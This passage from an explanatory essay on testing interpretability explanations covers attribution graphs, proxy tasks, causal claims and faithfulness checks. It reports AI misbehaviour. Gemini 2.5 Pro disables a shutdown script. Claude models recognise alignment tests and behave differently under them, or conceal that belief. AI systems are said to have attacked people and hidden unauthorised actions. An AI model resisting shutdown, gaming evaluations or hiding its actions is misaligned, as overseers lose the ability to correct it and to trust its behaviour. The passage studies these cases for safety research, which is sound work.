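Each explanation is right in three of the four runs. If the researcher tests only ordinary runs, where the city and state features match, both explanations are right every time. The city explanation does better if the researcher tests only the Dallas prompt, and the state explanation does better if they test only the Oakland prompt. An explanation in which either the city or the state features can produce "Austin" is right in all four runs.

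Méloux and co-authors also want researchers to report their uncertainty. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 30 of 40 independent runs, a score of 75%. A standard 95% confidence interval for that score is about 62% to 88%, so a rival explanation that scored 80% on another 40 runs wouldn't clearly be better.

This lets researchers pick easy questions and present the answers as a success, but they have to say which questions they picked, so readers can see what is missing. Other tests involve the same choice, though researchers often don't state it. Circuit faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are both special cases of this framework, with different questions and different measures of error. It is harder to find a set of questions that rules out all but one explanation, and the paper leaves this to future research.

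### Judging interpretability by its results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues now start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that should show whether the research is making progress toward that goal.

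The researchers came to this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's state from a few active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

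The favourite example of the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal state associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. This simple method didn't require tracing a feature chain, and the paper points out that it worked better than more complex ones.

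The team hasn't ruled out feature chains, and says researchers who can easily generate attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. For the Dallas chain, a suitable task might be to predict which cities Claude will get wrong when its Texas features are suppressed.

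Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task proves little if a different internal process could also pass it and then fail at the real goal. The failed classifiers illustrate this, because their training data didn't determine which features would remain useful elsewhere, so good performance on that data was a poor guide to performance on other data. Nanda and colleagues accept the danger and describe a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark and fail against real deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways the proxy could fail, testing it on different data and replacing it if it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers anticipating how the proxy will fail.

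Other critics worry about the effect on the field. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that if interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods on practical metrics, only research that wins on those metrics will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. One reader of the DeepMind post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual uses. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, because researchers enjoy that kind of work most.

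### Matching the words to the evidence

People who disagree about how much to test can still agree not to claim more than they have tested. Joshi and colleagues argue for this using a "causal ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three kinds of question:

1. Does A tend to occur with B?
2. Does changing A change B?
3. For this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

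Evidence that answers one question doesn't automatically answer the next. Here is how this applies to three sentences about the same feature:

| Sentence | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "The Texas feature is active." | A reading of its activation, and evidence that the label fits |
| "The Texas feature affects the answer." | Interventions in the original model, compared with similar changes to unrelated features |
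| "The Texas feature is how the model reasons." | Evidence that the city's effect normally passes through the feature, that other routes contribute little, and that this holds for new cities and wordings |

Even the first sentence makes two claims. The activation is a number that anyone can check, but "Texas" is an interpretation.

The second sentence needs its conditions stated. A careful version might be: "On 40 prompts about Texas cities, zeroing the feature lowered the logit of 'Austin' by 2 on average, and zeroing similar features lowered it by 0.3." These numbers are invented, but readers can tell from the wording what the researcher changed, on which prompts, and what the result was compared with.

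The third sentence claims much more, and it has the same problem as calling something *the* refusal mechanism. If mediation tests had gone well, a researcher could instead write, "On these prompts, most of the city's effect on the answer passed through the Texas features." This is less exciting than "how the model reasons", but someone could test it and find it wrong.

A doctor can't see what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a neural network twice, with and without a feature. The third rung is still difficult because the researcher must decide what else should stay the same. In the earlier example of self-repair, the effect of removing an attention head depended on whether a later head could respond. The question "What would have happened without this head?" therefore has no single answer until the researcher decides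 whether to let the later head respond. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a proper answer to such questions.

Careful wording takes very little effort and no more experiments. A researcher who has only looked at a graph can publish it and say so. How many more experiments are worth running depends on how people will use the explanation.

### When a wrong story costs time

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a small model recalls capital cities, and a graph suggests the Dallas chain. If the chain is wrong, the researcher might waste a few weeks on it. It makes sense to follow Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues and test the most important claim first. Suppressing the Texas features and, for comparison, a few random groups of features of the same size would take little work and could end the project before the researcher wastes that time.

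Olah's standard is too strict to require at the start, because a researcher who had to show that a transcoder was faithful before reading its graphs would never read any. It is more useful after a result has passed a first test. The researcher can then check whether the same steps appear with another kind of transcoder or in the model's own neurons. The random-network comparisons in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are worth running earlier, because they can expose a false lead before anyone builds on it.

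Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers explore freely for a period fixed in advance, then show that what they found helps with some objective task. Researchers may choose the task after exploring, which would be a serious flaw in a confirmatory study but is reasonable here. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and suggests extending the period only once if nothing has come of it. They think Lindsey's team has been successful enough to justify looser limits, but doubt that most researchers have.

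A wrong explanation does more harm if other people rely on it. The AI judge described earlier used the Dallas chain as its example of a good graph, so a mistake in that chain could affect which other graphs people chose to study. A well-known example therefore needs more testing than one in a researcher's notebook, even if both came from exploratory work.

### When a wrong story leads to the wrong repair

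Interpretability researchers are devoting more of their work to finding out why a model misbehaved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to mainly try to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

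Lindsey gives practical reasons for the move. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to find out why and explain it clearly to the public. These reasons aren't evidence of whether feature chains are accurate, since they could have led a team to change its priorities whatever it thought of its earlier explanations. But they mean more people may act on such explanations.

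Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even when told "please let us shut you down". Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the prompt made it clear that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

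Suppose the investigators had started with an attribution graph and found a chain from "shutdown" to "self-preservation" to "disable the script". They might have retrained the model to weaken its supposed self-preservation and left the conflicting instructions in place. Suppressing the "self-preservation" features might have seemed to confirm this explanation. But in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, suppressing random features usually removed the original answer too, so the investigators would need to run that control before believing the result.

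They would also need to test the claim behind the repair, that the model would resist shutdown even without a conflict. They could try to shut Gemini down after it has finished every problem. It should allow the shutdown if its earlier resistance came from confusion, but it might still resist if the cause was self-preservation. This test would be better evidence about which repair is right than another intervention on the same features.

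The clarified prompt is good evidence that the conflict mattered, and it may be the only fix needed for that prompt. It doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation in Gemini, because a model with such a tendency might still obey an explicit order. Joshi and colleagues accept that knowing a method works may be enough for exploration, but they argue that safety-critical uses also require people to ask why it works and when it will stop working. They note that edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rewords the question.

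Olah's concern about faithfulness matters most when the repair changes the model, since retraining can affect behaviour in situations nobody tested. An investigator who misidentified the mechanism could fix the test case and leave the cause untouched. But investigators often can't wait for a better transcoder, so they need other ways to catch mistakes.

One way to test an explanation is to check it with a method that doesn't share its weaknesses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a target model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct that state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions sound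 plausible, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model could invent the thoughts investigators are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is an especially useful check on a feature chain because the result doesn't depend on the features, labels or transcoder that produced the explanation.
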